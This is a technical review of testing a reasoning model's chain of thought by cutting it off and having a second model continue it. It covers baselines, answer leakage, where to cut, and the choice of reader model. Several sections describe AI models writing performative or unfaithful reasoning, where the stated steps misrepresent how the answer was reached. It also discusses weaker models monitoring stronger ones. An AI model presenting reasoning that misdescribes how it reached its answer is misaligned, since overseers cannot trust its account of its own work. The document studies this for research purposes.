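# Testing a chain of thought by having a second model continue it

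## What the test is and what it is meant to show

Reasoning models are language models that write out their working before they answer a question. To test that working, an experimenter cuts the text off partway, gives the first part to a second model, and checks whether that model answers the question better than it does unaided. An improvement is evidence that the text contained something another model could use. If there is no improvement, either the text contained little of use or that particular model could not use it.

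A chain of thought is the working that a language model writes out before its answer. Researchers found some years ago that a model often does better on hard questions if the prompt tells it to work step by step, and developers have since trained models to do this. Ballon, Verbeken and colleagues (2026), in *Probing the Trajectories of Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models*, describe the usual training method as reinforcement learning with two rewards, one for a correct final answer and one for keeping to the required format, with the reasoning inside designated markers. For difficult mathematics questions, Bachmann, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *The Potential of CoT for Reasoning*, mention chains of 128,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), roughly the length of a novel.

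Papers on this subject use different words for the same things, so this report uses the following terms. The trace is all the reasoning a model writes before its final answer, and a prefix is the part of the trace from its start to a chosen point. The author model writes the trace, and the reader model receives the prefix. Other papers call these models provider and receiver, sender and receiver, or teacher and student. The reader model either must answer immediately from the prefix (a forced answer) or may continue reasoning first (free continuation). The reader-only baseline is the reader model's accuracy on the same questions without a prefix, under the same answering conditions. The uplift is the reader model's accuracy with the prefix minus this baseline.

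### How fluent reasoning can carry nothing

*Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito, 2026) points out that developers optimise reasoning traces largely for the correctness of the final answer. That objective does not directly reward intermediate steps for being true, or for being steps the model actually uses.

A model sometimes settles on an answer before it writes out its reasoning. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) looked for this in two large models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B. They trained probes, small classifiers that predict a model's eventual answer from its internal activations. On MMLU-Redux, a set of exam questions that mostly call for recall, the probes predicted the final answer with high accuracy from the start of the reasoning, well before another model could predict it from the text alone. Boppana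 and colleagues call such reasoning performative. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the probes were much less accurate at the start and improved more closely in step with the text, most clearly for DeepSeek-R1.

A model can also settle on its answer partway through a trace. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, cut traces after every sentence and made the same model answer at each cut. Usually a single sentence took the model from no firm answer to its final one, and the sentences after that, many of them hedges and re-checks, did not change the answer. This shift often came after only 13–23% of the tokens for gemma-4-26B-A4B-it, and after 43–68% for gpt-oss-20b. Scalena and colleagues kept only traces in which the reasoning had improved the output, so the sentences before the shift did contribute to the answer. *The Last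 Word Often Wins* (2026) has further evidence that early reasoning contributes: when stopped after its first step, the model had the right answer in fewer than 5% of the trials that it eventually got right. How much of a trace has no effect on the answer seems to vary with the model and the task, and can't be judged from how deliberative the text sounds.

The words in a chain of thought may also be padding. Every extra token gives the model another round of computation, whatever the token is, and a model could in principle use that computation for something its text never mentions. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, replaced the chain of thought with rows of dots and found no gain in accuracy. This is evidence against the padding explanation for the model they used, but it does not settle the question for later models trained much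 more heavily on reasoning.

A model that is stuck on a problem can also guess the right answer. In the AIME, an American high-school mathematics contest, every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. Bachmann and colleagues show a long trace from the small model Qwen3-0.6B that ends in the correct answer, 80, along with a statement that the preceding reasoning does not support it. They also restarted models many times from successive points in their own traces and recorded how often each restart ended correctly. When the answer is a guess, the success rate stays close to zero until the very end of the trace. On the harder AIME-2024 questions, this late jump appeared in 20% of correct traces from Qwen2.5-1.5B and in none from the much larger Qwen3-32B.

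A grader who checks only final answers gives all of these traces full marks. A second model provides a different kind of check because it has none of the author model's internal state and must work from the question and the text.

### A worked example

Bachmann and colleagues illustrate the idea with a 1989 AIME problem that becomes easy once the solver has a single identity:

n(n+1)(n+2)(n+3) + 1 = (n² + 3n + 1)²

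For example, the author model might be asked for the square root of 28 × 29 × 30 × 31 + 1. Its trace might run as follows.

1. The four factors are consecutive whole numbers, so let n = 28.
2. Multiply the outer pair and the inner pair: n(n+3) = n² + 3n, and (n+1)(n+2) = n² + 3n + 2.
3. These two products differ by 2, so multiplying them gives one less than the square of the number between them. Adding 1 gives (n² + 3n + 1)², and the root is n² + 3n + 1.
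4. For n = 28 that is 784 + 84 + 1 = 869.

A small reader model given the question with no prefix has to multiply everything out to 755,161 and then take a square root, unless it finds the identity itself. It could make a mistake at many points. If it is also given steps 1 to 3, it only has to make a substitution. In this example, the reader makes 100 attempts in each condition and may write a few lines of working each time. The counts are invented to illustrate the pattern to look for.

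| Prefix given to the reader model | Correct out of 100 | Uplift (points) |
|---|---|---|
| None (reader-only baseline) | 30 | – |
| Step 1 | 31 | 1 |
| Steps 1–3 | 85 | 55 |
| Steps 1–4 | 99 | 69 |

The test is meant to detect uplift like the 55 points after step 3. The prefix at that point does not contain the answer, 869, so the reader model must have used the identity. Step 1 is true and sounds like progress, but it adds almost nothing to the question. Cutting after step 4 produces the largest uplift but the weakest evidence because of answer leakage, which means the prefix already contains the correct answer and the reader model need only copy it.

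The baseline matters just as much, because without it all 85 correct answers would seem to be due to the prefix, when the reader model would have got about 30 of them right anyway. The reader model must also answer under the same conditions with and without the prefix. If it had to answer at once without the prefix but could write several lines with it, part of the difference in scores would come from being able to write more.

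Bachmann and colleagues gave Qwen3-0.6B the opening portions of Qwen3-32B's traces on AIME-2025 contest problems, and as little as 20% of a trace improved its performance significantly. Traces from GPT-OSS-20B, which comes from a different developer and writes quite differently, also helped, though transfer within the Qwen family seemed to work better.

Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning that Travels*, found cases matching every row of the table, in proportions that varied by benchmark. On AIME questions, reader models that were forced to answer mostly became correct only once the answer had appeared in the prefix. When they could continue reasoning, they often became correct earlier by building on the partial trace. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark that relies on knowledge, the reader models' own competence accounted for much more of the result.

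### Informative, correct, faithful, legible

A prefix can help the second model even if the reasoning is unsound or doesn't show how the author model really reached its answer. Treating these properties as the same causes a good deal of confusion.

A prefix is informative if it raises a reader model's chance of the correct answer for reasons other than length, style or a copied answer. A trace can be informative even if its final answer is wrong. For example, if the author model derives the identity but then writes 748 for 28², a reader model given the derivation still has the information to answer correctly.

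A trace is correct if its steps hold and its final answer is right. The statement "The four factors are consecutive" is correct but nearly useless. Roytburg and colleagues give a more extreme example, a trace that consists only of the sentence "the answer is 5". It may well be true and is as short as a trace can be, but it shows no reasoning.

Models can agree with one another and still be wrong. In *Do explanations generalize across large reasoning models?*, Pal, Bau and Singh (2026) gave five models the same trace on questions that call for a medical calculation, after using another model to remove explicit statements of the answer. Sharing a trace raised the rate at which the models agreed with one another from 25% to as much as 66%, and some of the new agreement was on the same wrong answer. Aggarwal, Mishra and Awekar (2026) make use of such shared errors in *Evaluating Inter-Model Reasoning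 Transfer*. Two models that agree on the right answer may both have known it independently, but the second is unlikely to reproduce the first one's particular mistake by coincidence. A shared mistake is therefore good evidence that the trace transmitted the conclusion, though not that the trace's content was correct.

A trace is faithful to the extent that it "accurately represents the reasoning process behind the model's prediction", a definition Lanham and colleagues take from earlier work. An unfaithful trace can still help a reader model. The 1989 problem has been in print for decades, so a model might recall 869 from its training data and then compose the derivation. That derivation would be correct and would help a reader model as much as a faithful one, but it would misdescribe where the answer came from. Qwen3-0.6B's admission that it was guessing may be the reverse case, a remark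 that is plausibly faithful but doesn't help anyone solve the problem.

Legibility is the degree to which a given reader, human or model, can follow and use a trace. It depends on the reader, so a trace that states only an identity, with no hint of how to apply it, may be enough for a mathematician but useless to a very small model. Researchers have not agreed on a measure. Roytburg and colleagues list earlier work that variously counts a text as legible if weak verifiers can catch bad answers in it, if an AI judge rates it as something a human could follow, or if people find it interpretable. They focus on how easily weaker models can work with the text.

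How clear people find a trace does not always match how well other models answer from it. Pal and colleagues had 15 computer science and healthcare researchers rate traces on a handful of medical calculation problems. The participants found traces from GPT-OSS-20B significantly less clear than those from DAPO-Qwen-32B, yet when the five models answered from these two sets of traces, their average accuracy was almost the same, at 39% and 38%. Traces that produced more agreement between models did tend to get better human ratings, but the study compared only four kinds of trace, which is weak evidence for a general rule.

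Uplift most directly measures whether a prefix is informative. It also depends on legibility, since a reader model cannot benefit from a step it cannot follow. A null result could therefore mean either that the prefix is uninformative or that the reader could not follow it. Uplift is at best indirect evidence of correctness and faithfulness.

### Where the test came from

The main parts of the test are older than reasoning models. In *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020) had one language model read another's explanations and predict its output, whether or not that output was correct. They compared the predictor's success with a baseline in which it saw only the original input, and they controlled for explanations that gave the output away. The continuation test has a different target, but the baseline and the concern about leakage are almost the same.

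The idea of truncating the reasoning came from work on single models. Lanham and colleagues cut a model's chain of thought short and returned it to the same model to see whether the answer changed. A few months later, *Math-Shepherd* (2023) used a "completer" model to finish each partial solution several times, and scored the last step by the share of completions that reached the correct answer. Bachmann and colleagues call the probability of reaching the correct answer from a given prefix the prefix's "potential".

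If a model gives the same answer from half its own trace, the second half was probably unnecessary to it, but the model may have been able to produce that answer from the question alone. A different model has different knowledge and habits, and any improvement over its own baseline has to come from the text. It may also fail to make full use of the text. In *Reasoning Relay* (2025), the small model Gemma-3-1B-IT took over from LLaMA-3.1-70B-Instruct a quarter of the way through and reached 36.16% accuracy, against 60.80% when the larger model finished its own reasoning. Part of that drop is presumably due to the difference in size, although the paper also reports that handovers consistently worked better within a model family than between families. Most of the systematic work with a second model dates from 2026.

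### Who uses it

The test is partly of practical interest because, as Aggarwal and colleagues point out, many applications already pass text from one model to another. For example, a planner passes its output to a worker, a judge scores another model's reasoning, and models in a debate revise their answers after seeing each other's arguments. These systems depend on what the receiving model takes from the text it is given.

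Another motive for having a second model continue the reasoning is to cut costs. In *Truncated Reasoning Under a Budget*, Wang, Xue and colleagues (2026) stopped seven reasoning models after 1,500 tokens and passed the last 1,000 or so to Jev, a cheap model that picks among fixed options without writing text. If the reasoning model had already finished, they kept its answer. Accuracy across five multiple-choice benchmarks was 75.8%, about one point below letting the reasoning finish, at an estimated $1.29 per thousand questions instead of $4.44. Jev scored 68.0% when given the question without the trace, so someone who saw only the 75.8% would badly overestimate how much the partial reasoning contributed.

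In distillation, developers train a smaller model on a larger model's traces, and a trace that skips steps the smaller model needs may teach it poorly. A similar argument applies to oversight. If AI systems come to do work that people cannot check unaided, one proposal is to have weaker, better-understood models monitor their reasoning for errors. Roytburg and colleagues argue that this can work only if the weaker model can follow the trace well enough to find the gaps, and they treat its ability to continue the trace from a prefix as a measure of this.

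They ran their own version on 84,396 traces from 12 open models. They left out GPT-5, Claude-4.5-Sonnet and Gemini-3-Flash because the developers of those models release only summaries of the reasoning. A summary written afterwards may help a second model a great deal, but that would only show that the summary is useful. Outside researchers cannot run the test on the original reasoning.

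## Cutting the trace and choosing whether the second model answers or continues

### Which traces to use

Many commercial models return only a summary of their reasoning. Anthropic's current developer guide, *Thinking*, explains that a separate model writes this summary. Newer models such as Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 return the summary only on request, and no setting returns the raw chain of thought. AWS's *Differences in thinking across model versions* lists an earlier model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, as returning its full thinking and the Claude 4 models as returning summaries.

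A summary is a poor substitute for the full trace because its length bears no fixed relation to the length of the reasoning, so its halfway point could correspond to almost any point in the trace. A summary also leaves things out. *AgentBaton* (2026), a study in which one model takes over another's unfinished computer task, hints at what is lost. When GLM-5.3 or Kimi K3 had started the task, a cheaper model usually did better with the earlier context directly in its prompt than with a log file. This pattern did not hold for GPT-5.6 Sol, which the paper tentatively attributes to that model not exposing its full chain of thought, unlike the other two.

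Published tests therefore use traces from open-weight models such as Qwen3 and gpt-oss, and their results may not hold for the strongest closed models.

The experimenter must also decide whether to keep traces that end in a wrong answer. Dropping them makes sense if the aim is to find which parts of a successful solution are useful. But it also makes the traces look more useful than they would be to an overseer, who doesn't know halfway through a trace whether it will succeed. It is safer to keep all the traces and also report results for the correct ones separately, with their own baseline. If the author model solves the easier 70% of the questions, for example, the reader model's unaided accuracy will probably be higher on those than on the whole set, so the baseline has to come from the same 70%, or the uplift will look too large.

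The author model should write each trace in full before the experimenter cuts it. All the prefixes for a question then come from the same trace, so differences between traces cannot explain a change in accuracy from one cut to the next.

### Where to cut

The most natural places to cut are the ends of sentences or steps. Scalena and colleagues cut after each sentence, which let them identify the sentence at which a model settled on its answer. *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (2026) takes an answer after every reasoning step, plus one before any reasoning as a starting point. Cutting at steps requires a definition of a step. *How Much Thinking is Enough?* (2026) splits at blank lines, divides long paragraphs again at sentence boundaries next to words such as "Therefore", "Wait" and "Alternatively", and merges any piece shorter than 12 words with the step before it. Cutting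 at sentences or steps works well for finding which step matters, but less well for averaging over many questions, because one trace may have ten steps and another three hundred.

Cutting traces at equal shares of their tokens makes them comparable. Ballon and colleagues cut at every tenth of a trace's length, counted in the author model's own tokens, which let them average the resulting curves over about 12,000 questions. However, these cuts can fall anywhere in the reasoning. In one of their examples, a question about the density of exoplanets, the first tenth of a gpt-oss-20b trace ends with "density approx 5", in the middle of the number 5.5. Qwen3-4B wrote 7,639 tokens on the same question, and its first tenth had already reached the third of four options. A tenth of a trace can therefore contain different amounts of reasoning, even on the same question.

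A third option is to cut the trace after fixed numbers of tokens. Kou, Yang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Entertain, then Cancel*, where each model answered from prefixes of its own trace, cut at points from 0 to 2,048 tokens. They studied whether a model takes "some" to mean "some but not all" or reads it literally as "at least one". In Qwen3-8B, the share of "not all" readings rose from 35.8% with no reasoning to 52.0% after 128 tokens, then fell to 1.1% by the end. Fixed counts are good at catching a peak this early, whereas cuts at every tenth of a 5,000-token trace would begin at token 500 and miss it.

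Cheng and colleagues combine equal shares with sentence boundaries. They divide each trace into ten consecutive segments, choosing the sentence boundaries that minimise

Σ (ℓₖ − L/10)²

where ℓₖ is the number of tokens in segment k, L is the number in the whole trace, and the sum runs over the ten segments. If a trace has too few sentences to make ten segments, they fall back on plain token shares. This seems the best default for a first experiment, since it keeps traces comparable and rarely hands the reader model half a number.

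*Reasoning Relay* cuts by the author model's confidence instead. A model assigns a probability to every token it writes. The logarithm of that probability is close to zero for a token that was almost certain and strongly negative for an unlikely one. The study adds these logarithms up along the trace and cuts where the running total reaches 25%, 50% and 75% of its final value. Routine algebra then counts for little, and passages where several continuations were plausible count for a lot. As printed, the rule takes the first token i for which

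Lᵢ ≥ αLₙ

where Lᵢ is the running total, Lₙ the final total and α the chosen share. Both totals are negative, so the very first token would nearly always qualify. The rule works only with absolute values, |Lᵢ| ≥ α|Lₙ|.

Even then the cuts can bunch together. If five tokens have log-probabilities of −0.1, −0.1, −1.6, −0.1 and −0.1, the total is −2.0 and all three cuts fall on the third token. The cuts are more spread out in a long trace, but an unlikely token may only reflect an unusual choice of word. The experimenter also has to record the probabilities while the author model is writing.

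The number of cuts depends on the question. Two or three are enough to show whether partial reasoning helps. Ten give a usable curve but locate an event only to the nearest tenth of the trace, which is why Cheng and colleagues describe their own positions as coarse indicators. For some traces, *How Much Thinking is Enough?* uses 30 roughly evenly spaced cuts and takes the earliest one with a correct answer as the point where the answer became available. The answer may have become available earlier, between two cuts, so a coarse grid can place this point too late but not too early.

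Searching for that point by repeatedly halving the interval saves effort, but it assumes that a model stays correct once it has become correct. On GPQA Diamond, Ballon and colleagues found that when models read their own reasoning, they answered 7–11% of questions correctly with no reasoning but incorrectly with the full trace.

Before placing the cuts, the experimenter should also find where the correct answer first appears in the trace. *Does Your Reasoning Model Implicitly Know When to Stop Thinking?* (2026) shows a model that derived the right answer within 500 tokens and then wrote 452 more. Cuts within those 452 tokens would mostly measure whether the second model can copy the answer.

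Any rule that cuts at a share of the trace needs the finished trace, so it can be used in a laboratory but not for live handovers. *The Handoff Tax* (2026), which studies software agents, sets its cuts in advance at seven percentiles, from the 5th to the 50th, of the number of steps the first model takes when working alone. Half of those solo runs would have ended by the 50th percentile, so late handovers involve only the longer and probably harder tasks. An agent also leaves behind edited files, which can help the second model as much as any reasoning. The study therefore includes a condition in which the second model gets the task and the files but none of the earlier reasoning, which is the right baseline for agents.

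### Forced answers and free continuation

To force an answer, the experimenter gives the reader model the question and the prefix, followed by the marker that normally ends a model's reasoning, and then adds a cue that begins the answer. Cheng and colleagues use "Based on the reasoning so far, the final answer is:" for AIME. Their multiple-choice cue ends in an opening parenthesis, so the next token should be a letter. For free continuation, the experimenter leaves out the end-of-reasoning marker, and the reader model continues the prefix as if it were its own reasoning. It receives the same cue when it finishes reasoning.

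Models from different families use different markers for their reasoning and split text into tokens differently. Ballon and colleagues therefore transfer the trace as plain text and let the second model tokenize it. When a Qwen3 trace goes to a gpt-oss model, they also replace Qwen's markers with the gpt-oss equivalents.

The wording that closes the reasoning could also affect the results. For Qwen3 they added a sentence, suggested by its developers, about the user having limited time, which might push a model towards a hasty answer. Closing the reasoning without that sentence gave comparable results. Kou and colleagues made the same comparison with Qwen3-8B and found that thinking reduced "not all" readings by a similar amount either way, 21.8 points with the sentence and 24.4 without it.

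A forced answer is meant to capture what a model "already knows at a truncated reasoning state" (*Process Supervision of Confidence Margin for Calibrated LLM Reasoning*, 2026), not what it could discover by thinking further. When a second model answers, that knowledge comes partly from the prefix and partly from the second model's own training. The answer can also reflect a little further computation, because, as Boppana and colleagues point out, a model forced to answer can still combine information from all the preceding text in the few processing steps before it answers.

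In the worked example of the previous section, the prefix that ends with the identity leaves only 784 + 84 + 1 to work out, but a very small model could still get the sum wrong if it had to answer immediately. A low score on forced answers therefore doesn't show that the prefix contains nothing useful. Free continuation gives the reader model room to use an unfinished idea, but the result then depends on both the prefix and the reader model's own problem-solving.

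The baseline has to match the mode, as in the worked example. For forced answers, the baseline is the reader model's accuracy when it gets an empty reasoning block followed by the cue. For free continuation, it is the model's accuracy after its own complete reasoning, and this baseline is usually much higher.

*What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) found that forcing a forecasting model to answer without any reasoning cost 50 to 70 times less than letting it reason. The forced answer matched the model's usual reasoned answer on 67% of test questions, and reasoning added only 1.9 percentage points of accuracy. On tasks like this, the two modes may give similar results. The next study shows that contest mathematics is very different.

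Ending a model's reasoning forces it to answer immediately only if it can't keep reasoning in the answer section. *OS-Pruner* (2026) found that when it closed the reasoning very early, several models continued reasoning in the answer section, while GPT-OSS-20B gave only a bare answer. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B did something similar without being interrupted on a problem about multiplying polynomials. It only recalled the method in its reasoning, then did the multiplication in the answer. The usual remedy is to start the answer for the model and limit its length. *How Much Thinking is Enough?* ends its prompt with the opening of LaTeX's \boxed{}, the command models commonly use to frame a final answer, and allows at most 64 more tokens.

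The second model may instead ignore the prefix and answer from its own knowledge. Boppana and colleagues had a second model read partial traces and predict the final answer, and they let it reply "N/A" if the first model had not yet committed to one. This option discourages the second model from solving the question itself. It also means the experiment measures whether a conclusion is visible in the text, rather than whether the text helps with the problem.

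### Both modes on the same traces

Cheng and colleagues ran both modes on the same prefixes, using three author models and four weaker reader models, for twelve pairings. They used subsets of AIME and MMLU-Pro, which appeared in the previous section, and of ZebraLogic. ZebraLogic is a set of logic puzzles that ask, for example, who lives in which house and what each person owns. An answer counts as correct only if every entry is right. The table gives each model's accuracy, in per cent, after its own full reasoning.

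| Model | Role | AIME | MMLU-Pro | ZebraLogic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507 | Author | 84.44 | 81.22 | 96.04 |
| Qwen3-4B | Author | 70.00 | 75.61 | 90.21 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Author | 76.67 | 83.17 | 79.58 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Reader | 45.56 | 63.17 | 61.88 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | Reader | 15.56 | 40.73 | 8.12 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Reader | 36.67 | 61.95 | 24.58 |
| SmolLM3-3B | Reader | 40.00 | 63.41 | 10.21 |

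Each author model wrote one trace per question. Each reader model then attempted every prefix five times in each mode, and the majority answer counted. Twelve pairings, ten prefixes, two modes and five attempts make 1,200 runs per question. The main experiments took about 120 hours on four A100 GPUs.

Given the complete trace, the reader models almost matched the author models. The average gap was 0.17 percentage points on AIME, 0.46 on MMLU-Pro and 3.63 on ZebraLogic. Some of the ZebraLogic gap seems to come from badly formatted answers. The results with partial traces show that, on AIME at least, much of this close match comes from copying, so the complete-trace figures alone are not good evidence that reasoning passes between models almost without loss.

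For each trace, Cheng and colleagues compared the prefix in which the correct final answer first appeared (the point of leakage) with the prefix at which each reader model's forced answer was first correct. They counted only cases in which the author model was right and the reader model became right at some point. On AIME, 94.5% of first correct forced answers came at or after the point of leakage. The four reader models' accuracy curves were also nearly identical, although their unaided accuracies range from about 16% to 46%, so their differences in ability hardly mattered when they could only look for the answer.

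Free continuation on AIME gave nearly the reverse result, with 88.11% of first correct answers coming before leakage. In one example, the author model reached the answer 70% of the way through its trace. No reader model answered correctly before that point when forced to answer, but several solved the problem earlier, at different points, when allowed to continue reasoning.

The 88.11% overstates how much the prefixes helped. Qwen3-1.7B solves 45.56% of these problems unaided, and on those it may well be correct from the first prefix, long before any leakage, whatever the prefix contains. A reader model also gets another chance to be right at every cut, so some first successes will be luck.

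A narrower analysis addresses the first of these problems. Cheng and colleagues took the AIME cases in which the reader model failed without a prefix but succeeded when it freely continued one that did not yet contain the answer. Another model sorted these 494 prefixes by their main contribution, which was an approach in 235 (47.57%) and part of a derivation in 234 (47.37%). The remaining 25 (5.06%) were mixed or unclear.

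A problem about a game in which players remove one or four tokens shows what an approach can look like. The prefix only sets out the method: a position with n tokens is losing if the positions with n − 1 and n − 4 are both winning, so the solver should work upwards from small cases. A derivation goes further. On a problem about three non-negative whole numbers that add up to 300, the prefix had already reduced the second condition to

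100(ab + bc + ca) − abc = 2,000,000

and the reader model had only to finish the argument. The researchers agreed with the sorting in 42 of 50 cases they checked, so the near-perfect tie should not be taken literally. It does appear that a prefix can help a weaker model by pointing it in the right direction, before any substantial calculation is on the page.

The results on the other two benchmarks were different. The middle columns of the next table give the share of first correct answers that came before the complete answer had appeared. The last column, for ZebraLogic only, gives the average share of the puzzle's entries already in the prefix when the reader model first answered correctly.

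| Benchmark | Forced answer, before leakage | Free continuation, before leakage | Entries already given (forced / free) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME | 5.5% | 88.11% | – |
| MMLU-Pro | 64.4% | not reported | – |
| ZebraLogic | 40.1% | 77.1% | 82.8% / 37.7% |

On MMLU-Pro, most of the reader models' first correct forced answers came before the answer was available in the text. This is weak evidence that the reasoning was useful, because the models already differed in accuracy with no prefix and kept roughly the same ranking through much of the trace. Many of the early successes must reflect what the models already knew, or a lucky choice among ten options. Cheng and colleagues make the same point about free continuation on this benchmark, where they consider it hard to attribute a success to the prefix.

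ZebraLogic shows why a single point of leakage can mislead. Although 40.1% of first correct forced answers came before the complete solution, the prefix already contained most of the solution's entries by then, so the reader model had few left to work out. With free continuation, reader models succeeded when the prefix contained little more than a third of the entries, so they must have done much of the deduction themselves.

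These results depend on the method used to detect leakage. For AIME, the researchers searched the trace for the correct answer as a standalone number. This is reliable for an answer such as 869, but a small number like 12 may appear early for an unrelated reason, and the search would then record leakage before the model had solved the problem. That would make both forced answers and free continuation look more dependent on leakage than they are. For the other benchmarks, a separate model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, looked for an explicit statement of the answer, and it agreed with the researchers on all 50 examples they checked from each.

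Cheng and colleagues also tried to turn the test into a way of saving computation. If several reader models give the same answer from a prefix, perhaps the author model need not finish. Agreement has the advantage that nobody has to know the correct answer. The simplest version, which stops as soon as two reader models agree, works badly. On AIME it used about half of the trace with forced answers but cost 26.95 points of accuracy compared with the author model. Waiting until all four reader models agreed on the same answer at two consecutive cuts worked much better:

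| Benchmark | Forced: change in accuracy (points) | Forced: trace used | Free: change in accuracy (points) | Free: trace used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME | +1.51 | 81.56% | −0.74 | 73.67% |
| MMLU-Pro | −2.76 | 67.29% | −0.73 | 55.86% |
| ZebraLogic | −0.56 | 93.87% | +0.28 | 89.18% |

On AIME, 91.67% of these stable agreements came after the answer had leaked into the trace, compared with 66.89% when the four models had to agree only once. The rule therefore seems mainly to detect that the answer has appeared, and it saves the re-checking that follows. The figures leave out the compute needed to run four reader models at every cut, which is considerable if each one continues reasoning. Some of the savings reported for MMLU-Pro also look unreliable. With two reader models and free continuation, the paper reports using 57.41% of the trace when one agreement is required and 40.84% when two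 in a row are required, but a rule that waits for a second agreement can't stop earlier than one that stops at the first.

### When the reader model gives no usable answer

An interrupted model sometimes gives no usable answer, because it rambles or replies in a form the scoring program cannot read. Kou and colleagues included a trace in their trajectory figures only if the model gave a valid answer after every prefix. For Qwen3.5-9B on "some", this removed 1,163 traces and left 637, so they treat that model's results as indicative only. They left DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B out of the comparison because 39–54% of its answers after short prefixes were invalid. These models were reading their own reasoning, and a second model given a fragment in an unfamiliar style could plausibly do worse.

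Dropping traces this way is risky because the remaining traces are unlikely to be typical. They may be the ones in which the model reached a clear position early. The losses also grow with the number of cuts. If each answer has a 90% chance of being valid, independently of the others, only 43% of traces will have valid answers at all eight cuts. It is better to count an invalid answer as wrong, keep the trace, and report the share of invalid answers at every cut and in the baseline. A prefix can then raise accuracy just by making the reader model answer in the right format, but the reported shares would show this.

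An experimenter can also avoid the problem by reading the probabilities the model gives to each option instead of its written answer. Kou and colleagues used both measures, which did not always agree. They tested pairs of words such as "good" and "excellent", where "good" can suggest "not excellent". Qwen3.5-9B's written answers shifted sharply towards the suggested meaning within the first 32 to 64 tokens of reasoning, while the probabilities moved much less and continued to favour the literal meaning. An experimenter who had recorded only the written answers would have reported that the model suddenly switched interpretations.

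Using next-token probabilities to choose an answer can also mislead, as Ballon and colleagues found with Qwen3-8B. They asked for a single letter and took the option with the highest probability as the next token. Accuracy rose along the trace, then fell sharply between the 90% cut and the full trace, which made the last tenth of the reasoning look harmful. The drop was caused by formatting. About 27% of this model's full traces involved \boxed{}, and in those cases its forced answers leaned heavily towards "A". On GPQA Diamond, it chose "A" 82.2% of the time with the box and 16.5% without. On MMLU-Pro, its accuracy was 33.6% with the box and 71.6% without.

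The model was probably about to write a box, which left little probability for a bare letter, so the comparison among the letters picked up a meaningless preference. With the full trace, about a quarter of Qwen3-8B's probability went to tokens that were not answer letters, compared with 1–2% for Qwen3-14B and almost none for the gpt-oss models. Recording this share takes no extra work, and when it is high, the chosen letter may mean very little. An answer cue that already contained the opening of the box would probably have avoided this problem, provided the baseline used the same cue.

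## Choosing the second model

How much a prefix raises accuracy depends on the reader model as well as the text. A reader model that already solves almost every question has little room to improve, while a very weak one may gain nothing from excellent reasoning. A reader model from the author model's family may do well with the text mainly because the two models write alike.

### Too strong or too weak

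*Rewarding Progress* (2024) offers a theory of which model should do the continuing. The paper is about training, and it rewards each step of a solution for the progress the step makes. It measures progress with a second model, the prover:

progress of step k = Vₖ − Vₖ₋₁

where Vₖ is the prover's success rate when it continues from the end of step k. A strong prover completes the solution from a good step and a bad one alike, so both steps score zero. A prover that always fails would give the same two zeros. The paper therefore recommends a prover that is "complementary" to the model that wrote the steps, meaning that the prover's success rate differs clearly between that model's better and worse steps. The prover's view of progress should also correlate with the writer's own chances of success, since the aim is to improve the writer.

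The same argument applies to uplift. If we add up the progress of steps 1 to k, the intermediate terms cancel and leave Vₖ − V₀, which is the uplift at that cut because V₀ is the success rate with no prefix. The made-up figures below show the problem with both extremes.

| Reader model | No prefix | After a useful step | After a step in the wrong direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 97% | 98% | 96% |
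| Middling | 35% | 75% | 20% |
| Weak | 2% | 3% | 1% |

Only the middling reader model gives a clear signal about either step.

Roytburg and colleagues later suggested that, in training, a weaker model could produce the continuations used to reward each step. They cite a 2026 paper by Lee and colleagues in which training for transfer between models improved the models' abilities and needed fewer samples, though it did not show any effect on legibility.

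In published experiments, the second model has sometimes been too strong and sometimes too weak. When Aggarwal and colleagues had another model write 250 new arithmetic word problems, Llama3.1-70B solved all of them unaided, so a trace had no mistakes to correct. In Roytburg and colleagues' study, Llama-3.2-1B alone scored 25.3% on the four-option GPQA questions, about what guessing would give. The experimenters also had to force an answer after 98.5% of its continuations on GPQA because it had not finished.

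Even so, this tiny model averaged 52.5% across all cuts when it received correct traces. Some of that must be copying, and the two figures may not cover the same questions, but a low baseline doesn't prove that a reader model is too weak. A short pilot is a better guide, in which the experimenter can run each candidate once with no prefix and once with the complete trace. If the two scores are close and high, the candidate is too strong. If they are close and low, it probably can't use the text.

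### The reader-only baseline

Matching the baseline to the test means keeping the questions, instructions, sampling settings, token limit and scoring rule the same in both runs.

Published benchmark scores cannot replace a baseline measured with the experiment's own prompt. *Reasoning Relay* quotes a published score of 48.0% for Gemma-3-1B on MATH, a set of competition problems, but measured only 36.28% with its own prompt. Given the first quarter of another model's trace, Gemma-3-1B scored 41.76%. The prefix therefore raised the score by 5.48 points over the measured baseline, but would appear to have lowered it by 6.24 points if compared with the published score.

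Whether the second model continues the trace inside its reasoning block or in its ordinary response can matter just as much. Roytburg and colleagues tried Qwen3-4B as a reader model both ways on the same 151 MATH problems, and its accuracy with no prefix was 16.8 points higher in the reasoning block. An experimenter who took the baseline from one setting and the prefix results from the other could create or hide an uplift of that size.

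The token limit also needs to be chosen deliberately. Bachmann and colleagues count the prefix towards a total of 32,000 tokens, so a reader model that receives 12,000 tokens of reasoning can write only 20,000 more. This prevents a longer prefix from improving the score just by allowing a longer solution. Roytburg and colleagues instead allow 1,024 new tokens after every prefix, which is also reasonable as long as the reader model gets the same limit when it works alone.

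The baseline should get more attempts than any single cut, because the experimenter subtracts it from every value on the curve. An error of three points in the baseline shifts the whole curve by three points.

### How an early prefix can lower accuracy

*Reasoning Relay* reports enough data to calculate uplift for four pairs of models. Two reader models continued traces from two author models on the 5,000 MATH test questions, with one attempt per prefix. The table gives accuracy in per cent, with the uplift in brackets. The cuts are measured as shares of the trace's total log-probability, as described in the previous section.

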